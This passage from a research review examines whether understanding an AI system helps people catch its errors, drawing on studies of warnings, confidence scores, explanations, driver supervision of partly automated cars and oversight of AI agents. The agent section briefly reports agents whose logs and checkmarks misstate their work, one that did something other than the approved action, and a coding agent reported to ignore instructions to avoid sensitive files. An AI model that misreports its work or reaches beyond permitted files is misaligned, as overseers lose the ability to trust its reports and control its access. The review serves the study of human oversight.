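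The third experiment found no such benefit, although it used the same warning as the second. People who saw the system's advice misjudged about a third of the samples that the system got wrong, with or without the warning, while people who never saw the advice misjudged only 4%. When the researchers switched the system off, people continued to make its mistakes. They misjudged 24% of such samples if they had not seen the warning and 15% if they had, compared with 6% for people who had never had the system's help. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant.

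Knowing how often a system fails did not protect people from its errors. In the first experiment, the students who got no figure estimated afterwards that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong, which was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates. Yet they had followed more of the bad advice than either of those groups.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score gives a figure for each output, such as "92% confident", so it can point people to the outputs most likely to be wrong. How much it can help depends on how well it separates right outputs from wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested a score that ranked right answers above wrong ones about 79% of the time. Someone who followed only a score like that would have a sensitivity of about 1.1. Such a score would greatly help someone judging hotel reviews, but not someone who can see the answer in a tissue sample.

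A system's confidence scores can also all be too high. Suppose a system claims 95% confidence in outputs that it gets right 80% of the time, and 75% in outputs that it gets right half the time. People who believe these scores will accept too many outputs. But the lower score still shows which outputs to check first, so people who learn that the scores are too high can correct for it. This kind of miscalibration mainly affects response bias, whereas a score that doesn't separate right outputs from wrong ones can't improve sensitivity. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that few studies have compared well-calibrated scores with miscalibrated ones.

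Language models can also express confidence in words. According to UC Irvine, Steyvers and colleagues added phrases such as "I am not sure" to answers in which the model had low internal confidence. This improved readers' sensitivity, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Studies of confidence scores have had mixed results, according to a short review by Parakh, Bowers and Feigh in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*. They suggest that a low score should make people rely less on that output but may increase their trust in the system as a whole, because it seems to know its own limits. They plan to test this with a strategy game in which players get advice from two AI agents and report after each round what patterns they have noticed in the agents' errors. However, their main measure of good reliance counts how often players accept confident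 advice and reject unconfident advice, so a player who caught a confident mistake would score lower on it.

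## Do explanations given alongside an AI system's outputs help?

Explanations shown with an AI system's outputs help people catch errors mainly when they make the outputs easier to check. They can also teach people when to rely on the system, but the best evidence comes from an experiment in which players got a lot of guidance on how to use the explanations. Other explanations just make people more willing to accept outputs, whether the outputs are right or wrong.

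### Explaining one output or the whole system

A global explanation describes a system as a whole, as a lesson on how the system works does. A local explanation covers a single output, for example by marking the words that led a system to classify a hotel review as fake. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* that most research concerns local explanations and that global ones are harder to produce.

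Even an accurate local explanation can teach people little about other cases, since the same fact may affect another loan applicant's result differently. To predict the system's outputs in new cases, people have to see many explanations, find a pattern in them and extend it correctly.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), participants watched an AI agent play StarCraft II, a strategy game about commanding armies, and then predicted its next action in eight new situations. Four of these involved a chain of causes that the explanations had already covered, but with different numbers. The other four required people to combine chains from different examples. People who had seen explanations based on causes and effects predicted better than the comparison groups, but they did not trust the agent significantly more.

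In other experiments, better mental models did less to help people predict the system. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 124 people in which only a combination of two types of explanation improved mental models of a game-playing agent. The combination took a lot of mental effort to follow, and in some situations the people who saw it predicted the agent's next action worse than anyone else. *Improving User Mental Models of XAI Systems with an Inclusive Design Approach* (2024) describes how a system's explanations were redesigned to suit people who solve problems in different ways. The 69 participants engaged more with the new explanations and scored higher on a measure of their mental models, but they were no better at predicting what the system would do.

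Sometimes an AI system's behavior has no general pattern to learn. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar. It seemed to dodge enemies skillfully, turning into a side street at the last moment. But when they removed the enemies, or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score fell sharply. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations. If someone had explained a turn by saying that the agent was avoiding an enemy, people would have expected it to avoid enemies elsewhere, and they would often have been wrong.

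### Learning when to hand over control

In their main experiment, Druce and colleagues had players with 50 to 100 hours of experience play a small StarCraft II game. Each player had two groups of five marines to defend a base against waves of three enemies. They could command both groups or hand one to an AI agent. They earned 20 points for each marine that survived a wave, and up to 100 more for keeping a supply depot intact.

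The researchers planted weaknesses that made the agent do badly in about a third of the waves. For example, whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the agent's marines stopped attacking and walked toward the enemy. A player who handed over a group in this situation was relying on the agent too much, but one who never used the agent lost its help in the other waves.

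Players first played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after receiving explanations. They saw the explanations while watching a replay, not during play, and could select any of the agent's actions to see which factors had led to it and what would have changed it. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming* gives an example in which the agent would have moved elsewhere if more than two enemies had been in the top half of the screen. Each explanation covered only one action, but players could compare many of them to work out a general rule.

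Their mental models improved after the explanations, and so did their scores and their choices about when to use the agent. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations. Once they understood the agent's weakness, some players also positioned their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left so that the agent could work normally. This is good evidence of a useful mental model, because they had to predict a failure to prevent it.

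The size and reliability of the improvement are hard to judge because Druce and colleagues do not state how many people took part or how many points they gained. Charles River Analytics' *CAMEL*, a summary by the company that led the project, reports the same improvements, also without figures. Players always received the explanations last, when they had the most practice. The researchers don't mention a control group that spent the same time on replays without explanations, so players may have learned something from the replays themselves.

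Players also had far more help than most users get, because an experimenter taught them to use the software and walked them through the explanations. In an earlier study by the same team, 22 people used similar explanations with a system that identified pedestrians. According to Charles River Analytics, the explanations increased people's trust in and acceptance of the system, but not their ability to predict it.

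### Beliefs that are hard to change

The StarCraft players' expectations came from commercial games, whose developers make sure computer-controlled characters nearly always behave as expected. Although the agent did well in most waves, several players decided it was terrible after a few bad failures and were reluctant to use it at all.

Others described the agent as if it were a person, saying it was overwhelmed or scared of big enemies. One player thought it deliberately went after the biggest enemy and had to be rescued. Druce and colleagues use this as an example of how people read goals and tactics into simple behavior, such as attacking whatever is nearest.

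Some players understood the correct explanations but rejected them because no human would fail that way. If a player thinks of the agent as a nervous soldier, it makes no sense that an odd number of marines would stop it from fighting. These players might have passed a comprehension quiz about the explanations but would still have mispredicted the agent.

Druce and colleagues suggest that people form such beliefs quickly because rough mental models usually let them work with other people almost at once. Warning players in advance about the agent's abilities was important but not enough. Showing them contrasting examples of good and bad play, with consistent explanations in terms of the game, also helped. The experimenters also had players read explanations aloud and say what the explanations meant, several times, before exploring on their own.

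First impressions can also influence how well people catch errors. In the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, participants checked whether a kitchen was following its rules, using an AI tool that recognized actions and objects in cooking videos. Some rules depended on things the tool recognized well, and others on things it recognized badly. The researchers varied which rules came first and whether the tool explained its answers.

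People who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more errors because they relied too much on its answers, yet they had a more accurate picture of what it could do. People who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but they underestimated the tool. Knowing a system's strengths is therefore not enough for good oversight, because a person who correctly believes that a tool is good at most things can still miss its mistakes.

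This result also matters for experimental design. The mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, so the radiologists may have relied on the AI system more than they would have if some of those early suggestions had been wrong.

### Making outputs cheaper to check

Explanations might also help people catch errors without improving their mental models. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check an output by weighing the effort against the benefit. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

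A simple version of this argument shows when that happens. Suppose a right answer is worth *B* to someone, and they believe that the AI system's answer is right with probability *p*. Accepting the answer is worth *p* × *B* on average. If checking always leads to the right answer but costs *c* in time and effort, it is worth *B* − *c*. The person should therefore check if

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *B*

If a right answer earns 50 cents and the system is right 80% of the time, checking is worthwhile when the person values the effort it takes at less than 10 cents. An explanation changes whether they check only if it moves that value from above 10 cents to below it. If the task is easy, people will check without an explanation. If the explanation takes as much effort to follow as the task itself, they may not check even with one. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit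 because their explanations took this much effort to follow. In a reading comprehension task, for example, studying the system's explanation can take as much effort as reading the passage.

They tested the argument in five experiments with a total of 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could reject it without solving the maze. They spread the wrong suggestions over mazes with short, medium and long solutions, so that people could not learn to distrust the AI on mazes of a particular length.

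| Change | Maze size | Acceptance of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added | 10 × 10 | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added | 25 × 25 | No clear change |
| Highlighted path added | 50 × 50 | Lower |
| Path highlighted instead of written out ("left, up, right...") | 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 | Lower |
| Path turned blue after crossing a wall | 50 × 50 | Fell to zero |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | Lower |

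The pattern fits the argument. The highlighted path helped only with the largest mazes, where it saved the most work. It also made people's answers on those mazes more accurate, which would not have happened if it had only made them more suspicious. Written directions, which are tedious to trace through a maze, helped no more than a suggestion with no explanation. A larger bonus made checking more worthwhile without changing the system or the explanation.

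Some of these comparisons are weaker than others. The researchers recruited the group with written directions after the group with highlighting, rather than assigning people to the two at random. Only 15 people saw the blue paths, and each of them saw about three wrong suggestions.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. People chose between solving a maze with only a suggestion for 100 credits and solving one with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower offer to estimate the amount at which each person would find the two options equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one. In medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

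The maze explanations were unusually useful for checking answers because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that many real explanations don't show whether an output is right. For example, highlighting the part of a photo that led a system to call an animal a wolf may leave the viewer just as unsure whether it is a wolf. People can also check a maze path at a glance, but a doctor might need to order another test to check a diagnosis, whatever the explanation.

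### When explanations get in the way

An explanation can also make errors harder to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues gave people a model that estimated apartment prices and showed some of them how it calculated each estimate. As Nourani and colleagues note, people found simple models with few inputs easier to predict. But people who could see the calculations were less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

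Like the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, this casts doubt on the idea that people who can predict a system will also catch its errors. To notice a bad price estimate, a person has to look at the apartment and see what is unusual about it. Someone who studies the model's arithmetic instead may find it correct and accept the estimate.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked. These explanations give reasons to believe an answer, but don't necessarily describe how the language model arrived at it. So they are a poor way to learn how the model works, though they may still help people check an answer.

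Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The researchers prepared the explanations with ChatGPT and found the sources with Perplexity, an AI search engine.

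| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.10 |

The last column is calculated from the group averages. Some values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the chatbot's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

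Explanations made people reject fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is mostly a change in response bias. They also made people more confident, even in wrong answers. Sources improved sensitivity, since people rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit for wrong answers.

Sources probably helped partly by making answers easier to check, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't click. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on a question. They chose whether to click, so they may simply have been more careful.

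Even among people who clicked, nearly two thirds accepted the wrong answer, although the sources were generally accurate. The effort argument is one possible explanation, since participants received a flat $3.75 and their only reward for reading a source carefully was the satisfaction of being right.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, 83% of those with consistent explanations and 73% of those with no explanation. Someone who knows nothing about language models can spot such a contradiction, so an explanation can expose an error without improving anyone's mental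 model. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. People also accepted most of these wrong answers despite the contradictions, so they may not check an explanation even when checking is easy.

### Better mental models or cheaper checking?

Neither account easily explains all of these results. The StarCraft players saw no explanations while playing, so easier checking can't be why they used the agent better. They had to remember something about when it failed. In the mazes, errors had no pattern to remember, so the benefit can't have come from knowing the system's error boundary.

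The two accounts are compatible, because a mental model and an explanation can affect different parts of the same decision. In the formula above, knowing the error boundary changes *p*, the person's belief that a particular output is right. A StarCraft player who sees an enemy in the bottom left and counts an odd number of marines has good reason to set *p* close to zero. A highlighted path changes *c*, the effort of checking whether the output is right, so it is useful even to someone who has the same *p* for every maze.

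To find out which mechanism is at work in a given case, researchers could use a system with some errors that follow a rule and others that occur at random. They would randomly assign people to study explanations beforehand, see them next to each output, do both or do neither. The accounts make different predictions:

| Measure | If explanations improve mental models | If explanations only make checking cheaper |
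|---|---|---|
| Prediction test with outputs and explanations hidden | Scores rise | Scores stay the same |
| Errors caught after researchers remove the explanations | Benefit remains | Benefit disappears |
| Random errors | Little benefit | As much benefit as for other errors |
| Outputs people choose to check | Mainly the kinds that are often wrong | More outputs of every kind |

Removing the explanations would not be a sufficient test by itself, because people may have become better at the task, as the chess players studied by Shymanski and colleagues seem to have done. They would then continue to catch more errors without knowing anything new about the AI system. The prediction test helps to rule this out if people have to predict which outputs will be wrong before they can work out the answers themselves. Vasconcelos and colleagues didn't include such a test, and Druce and colleagues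 didn't vary how much effort checking took.

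## What do studies of drivers supervising partly automated cars show?

What people learn about a partly automated car affects what they think it can do and how ready they are to take control. There is much weaker evidence that this knowledge helps them take over in time. In one series of experiments, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle even though the researchers had explained the car's limits beforehand.

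Many new cars can control their speed and lane position at the same time, which engineers call Level 2 automation. The driver still has to constantly watch the road and take over when the system can't handle a situation, sometimes without an alert. Ordinary drivers therefore do the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge considered difficult, usually with no special training.

Driving also makes the effect of a mental model easier to see. In several of the experiments with text or math, people missed errors because they couldn't do the task themselves. But any licensed driver can recognize a stationary car in the lane. If a driver looks straight at it and doesn't brake, the reason probably has to do with what they expect their own car to do.

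### Warnings fade if nothing goes wrong

Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested how an initial description of a system affects drivers' beliefs about it over time. According to Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, 51 people used adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator. One group of 17 read a correct description of the system. A second group read a description that left out the system's problems, and a third read about problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of highway three times within six weeks.

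The groups' beliefs differed at first but moved toward those of the correctly informed group. Trust developed differently, growing steadily among drivers who had read the correct description, even though they encountered the system's problems. It also grew among those who had read about imaginary problems, but from a lower starting point. Among drivers who had read the idealized description, trust fell over the three drives and did not recover.

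The researchers also measured how alert drivers were to possible problems by giving them a visual task throughout each drive. They assumed that drivers would do less of the task when they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers cut back on it in situations that the system might not handle, while drivers with the idealized description did so only after they had encountered the problem once. The accurate description therefore made drivers cautious before they had encountered a problem, which matters on a real road because the first encounter could be a crash.

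Drivers who had read about imaginary problems were already less alert to them by the second drive. Forgetting a false warning is harmless, but drivers may also forget a true warning about a rare problem, since most drives don't involve that problem. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, by Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, followed 15 drivers who had read the owner's manual and drove the same route on a real road ten times in two months. Their trust leveled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours. Limitations that they had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models.

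Beggiato recommends periodically reminding drivers of a system's limits. A driver who puts a distracting task aside is in a better position to take over, but these results concern beliefs and attention and don't show whether anyone took over sooner.

### The same facts with a different emphasis

Drivers can also form different beliefs from the same information. In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) had 90 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a Level 2 system. The researchers hid the brand and gave the system one of two invented names.

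Half the participants learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasized the system's limits and the driver's responsibility, while the other half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasized what the system could do. In each group, participants got a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. Both versions contained the same safety information, but the AutonoDrive guide had a photo of a smiling driver with her hands behind her head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limitations quickly and in a flat voice. After the training, participants drove about 31 miles on a highway.

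| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs after the drive** | | |
| Knew that the system does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 84% | 44% |
| Knew that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| **Behavior during the drive** | | |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Took more than 5 seconds to retake the wheel | 6% | 23% |

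After the training, 88 of the 90 participants knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, so a quiz about the driver's role would have shown almost no difference between the groups. But when the researchers described eight possible collisions, such as a deer walking toward the lane, the AutonoDrive group was more confident in every case that the car would avoid a crash by itself. In most of these cases, the system probably wouldn't have done enough to avoid one.

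The drive did not correct these beliefs. The DriveAssist group became more confident about five of the eight collisions, while the AutonoDrive group's confidence did not change significantly. The share of DriveAssist drivers who wrongly thought the system would slow down for a tight curve if they had set the speed too high rose from 27% to 62%. Singer and Jenness suggest that drivers formed a good general impression from a smooth drive and extended it to situations they had not met. In the simulator, by contrast, drivers did encounter the system's problems and their beliefs became more accurate, so experience seems to correct beliefs only about the failures that people see.

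The results on takeovers are less clear. Near the end of the road, the system beeped, flashed a red light and immediately returned control to the driver. The AutonoDrive group had more very slow responses, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people responded within four seconds (*p* = 0.22). The type of training did make a significant difference (*p* = 0.043), and people who had seen the demonstration were the least likely to respond in time. Yet the demonstration had little effect on their answers about what the system could do. Watching a researcher use the system successfully may have made people more relaxed without changing any belief that the questionnaire measured.

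This was a weak test of oversight. If drivers were slow to take the wheel, a researcher in the passenger seat told them to, and Singer and Jenness note that some participants may have been waiting for this. The beeping alerted drivers that they had to act, so the test did not measure whether they could notice a failure themselves. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so having both hands off the wheel was not a mistake in itself. Because the name, pictures and tone all changed together, the study can't show which of them mattered.

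### Failures without an alert

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested how drivers respond when nothing alerts them. They modified a car so that its automatic steering could be more or less capable, and trained 96 drivers to expect either the more capable or the less capable version. Some drivers got the version they had not been trained to expect.

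After about 45 minutes on public roads, participants drove on a test track, where the researchers had them text, watch a video or just drive. On the seventh of 12 runs, a safety driver in the back seat used a hidden steering wheel to make the car drift out of its lane for some participants. For the others, the car in front swerved on that run to reveal a much slower vehicle.

Just before the surprise event, drivers who had learned to expect a capable system had about three times the odds of having their hands off the wheel most of the time. The 95% confidence interval was 1.0 to 9.4, so the effect could be very small or very large. Neither the training nor the car's real capability significantly affected how long drivers took to resolve the event. Thirteen participants had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after six seconds.

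However, the timing was an imperfect measure of what drivers did, because the cruise control could slow the car on its own and the researchers counted the emergency as resolved once the car matched the slower vehicle's speed. Several drivers who were watching the road didn't brake because they wanted to "see what the car would do".

In a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness summarize, introductory material did affect how drivers intervened. Drivers whose material promoted trust spent more time looking at another task, responded more slowly to a critical handover, and were more likely to crash than drivers whose material lowered trust. The simulated car had a Level 3 system, which lets drivers stop watching the road until it signals them to take over, so the effect may be smaller when drivers have to watch continuously.

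### Drivers who knew the limits and still crashed

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, studied what happens after automation has worked almost perfectly for a long time. Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving supervised a car as it followed another car around a test track for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car in the lane about three seconds ahead. The obstacle had also been briefly visible more than ten seconds before their car reached it.

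In the first of three experiments, 30 people got short instructions that said the car was designed to drive itself for the whole route but asked them to supervise it. Eleven looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when an obstacle appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked automatically.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake. It reminded drivers to look at the road, and it reminded some of them to keep their hands on the wheel too. One group read a two-page manual about the system's limits and their own responsibility. The rest had 30 minutes of classroom training, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road, and they were shown videos of situations in which the driver would have to act.

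| Preparation | Obstacle | Hands-on-wheel reminders | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Garbage bag | No | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Garbage bag | No | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Garbage bag | Yes | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Inflatable car | No | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Inflatable car | Yes | 5 of 15 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison between the manual and the classroom training, because both groups faced the same obstacle and neither got hands-on-wheel reminders. The crash rates were similar, but the groups were so small that the extra training could have had a large benefit or none. The experiments had no untrained group in a car that didn't brake, so they can't show how many crashes the instructions prevented, but they do show that explaining the limits didn't stop every driver from crashing.

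Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analyzed the same 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, and high-trust drivers generally responded later than low-trust drivers or not at all. Some hit the obstacle without touching the steering wheel. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel still crashed.

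Inattention may also have contributed to the crashes. The researchers examined where drivers looked during three five-second periods before the obstacle. Of the 16 drivers who crashed after the classroom training, 38% glanced away during one period, and about half did so in each of the other two. Drivers who avoided the obstacle glanced away much less often. However, all five drivers who crashed after reading the manual were looking ahead for the last five seconds. Expecting the car to cope may have made people look away, so the effects of attention and expectations are difficult to separate.

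The trust ratings were also collected after the event. Drivers who had just swerved around a garbage bag might have reported less trust in the car for that reason, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) found that the mental models of its 26 drivers influenced how they reacted when the cruise control failed, but their trust did not. The two findings may be less contradictory than they seem, because Victor and colleagues asked how far people had trusted the car to handle the particular situation they had faced. That rating is close to a prediction of what the car would do, and so to a measure of the mental model.

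Victor and colleagues suggest that half an hour of nearly faultless automated driving can override what people learn in training. This is plausible, but they don't report testing what drivers remembered just before the obstacle appeared. Some drivers may have forgotten the warning, while others may have remembered it without connecting it to the object in front of them. Periodic reminders would help drivers who forgot, but those who didn't make the connection might need practice at recognizing such situations.

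Experiencing one failure did not reliably prepare drivers for another. For the 16 drivers who had read the manual, the car drifted slowly into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of them did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag.

It is also unclear how many people would have hit the obstacle in an ordinary car, because no group drove manually. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* provides such a comparison in a simulator. Drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later when supervising a hands-off system than when driving manually.

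### What applies to other AI systems

The findings about beliefs seem the most likely to apply outside driving, because they don't depend on speed or physical danger. Someone warned that a chatbot invents references could forget the warning after months without noticing one, just as drivers forgot the limitations they never encountered. A product's name and promotional pictures could also raise users' expectations even if they read an accurate list of its limits. None of the driving studies tested these predictions.

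The results on takeovers are harder to transfer to other AI systems. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake may lose the only chance to avoid a crash, while a lawyer who is unsure about an AI-written summary can usually stop and read the original ruling. Expecting the system to cope is therefore less dangerous when people have time to check and something prompts them to.

But errors in text and code can be much harder to notice than an obstacle in the road. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues often checked the code without testing for the right problem. Drivers had a danger in plain view and had to realize that the car would not deal with it. The driving studies therefore provide little evidence on whether understanding a system helps people find errors that they have to look for.

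These studies also provide little evidence about sensitivity. In the test-track experiments, each driver met one obstacle, and Victor and colleagues do not report how often drivers took control unnecessarily. A low crash rate among drivers with little trust could therefore reflect either general suspicion or a more accurate mental model. To distinguish the two, researchers could include situations that look dangerous but that the system handles well, and test whether drivers who know its limits avoid taking control.

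## Can people who understand an AI agent supervise its work?

Understanding an AI agent probably helps people most before it starts work, when they decide what to delegate and what the agent shouldn't be able to access. There is much less evidence that understanding the agent helps people find mistakes in its work. In one experiment, a display that listed the agent's assumptions made people faster and more confident, but they caught no more wrong answers than without it.

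### What a mental model of an agent contains

Unlike a partly automated car, which does one job in plain view of its driver, an AI agent chooses its own steps and carries out many of them unseen. These steps can include reading and changing files, running commands or buying things online. Its supervisor has to predict what the agent will do along the way as well as whether the final answer will be right.

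Supervisors need to know, among other things, what an agent can access. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues describe a programmer who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore. That programmer might leave a file of passwords in the project folder, where the agent can read it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) catalogs problems that users have reported, including a complaint that OpenAI's coding agent Codex followed neither .gitignore nor instructions to avoid sensitive files. An agent could read sensitive files and still write flawless code, so a study that scored only the code would miss the harm.

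Users may not know what kind of limit they are relying on. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) uses the term "perceived control contract" for the boundary a person has in mind when deciding whether an agent may proceed without asking again. That boundary may be a written rule the model reads on every turn, or a sandbox (a closed-off environment) that may or may not cover a particular file. It may also be only an assumption the person has formed from watching the agent, since someone who has never seen an agent delete a file can easily conclude that it can't.

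The supervisor also needs to know about:

- The agent's plan. One programmer told Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, about approving an action and then seeing the agent do something different.
- Its assumptions, which fill the gaps in its instructions. An agent that works out the cost of a family's trip to an aquarium may have to assume which day they will go.
- Its current state. A developer told Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, that an agent sometimes makes an important technical decision, loses track of it hours later and makes a different one.
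- The reliability of its reports. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, describe a user who believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, when the agent had added only two.

Researchers could adapt prediction tests to cover all of these. For example, they could ask people whether an agent will be able to open a certain file, or what it will do if it can't find a price, and then run the agent to check.

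### What users say they know

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood agents' behavior only partly or not at all, but 73% of the survey respondents claimed full understanding. 63% of the survey respondents had doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed to do, so at least 36% had these doubts and also claimed full understanding.

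These answers don't necessarily conflict, since a person who understands agents well may know that agents' reports are unreliable. But the interviewees mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how an agent decides when to ask for permission or what happens to their data. Like other self-ratings, the 73% is better evidence of confidence than of knowledge.

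People also compare agents to human colleagues. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft developers who were early users of tools that combine several agents. The developers pictured the agents as teams with roles such as assistant and reviewer. This comparison helps people understand how the agents divide the work, but it could also lead them to expect a "reviewer" agent to stop other agents' mistakes. The developers reported that errors spread from one agent to the next and that agents got stuck in loops.

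Users' misunderstandings come partly from how agents work. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports a think-aloud study with 31 people that found five barriers to using agents, including mistaken mental models and premature trust. The researchers linked the mistaken mental models to long stretches of autonomous work and to plans and boundaries that agents don't show.

### Three studies of agent displays

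Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether people can find an agent's mistakes from the record it leaves. They used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser, and ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to add a pizza to a shopping cart, list every tuna appetizer on a recipe website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The display showed each action with explanations, summaries and screenshots, and participants could step in at any time. The result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the recipe task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task.

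Participants missed small errors that changed the answer. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website but trusted it anyway. Most participants found the record too long and repetitive.

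The second study compared three shorter summaries of finished work. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. With each design, people judged two wrong answers and one right one.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per answer |
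|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This may be why people did worst on wrong answers with the flowchart, which emphasized the process most. But each design was tested with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the differences. People also spent the most time with the specification.

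For the third study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the averages the researchers report.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
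| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers, and people missed as many errors as before. They found errors about 40 seconds faster on average, but this difference could be due to chance because there were so few participants. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

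The new display relied on the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green checkmark. The researchers suspect that these checkmarks raised participants' confidence. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

The study leaves open whether understanding an agent helps people supervise it. The display showed people what the agent had assumed in a particular task, but nobody taught them how it tends to fail or tested whether they could predict its failures. Someone who knew that the checkmarks could be wrong would have had a reason to open the evidence behind them. Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference in results between the displays.

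### The shortcuts of experienced developers

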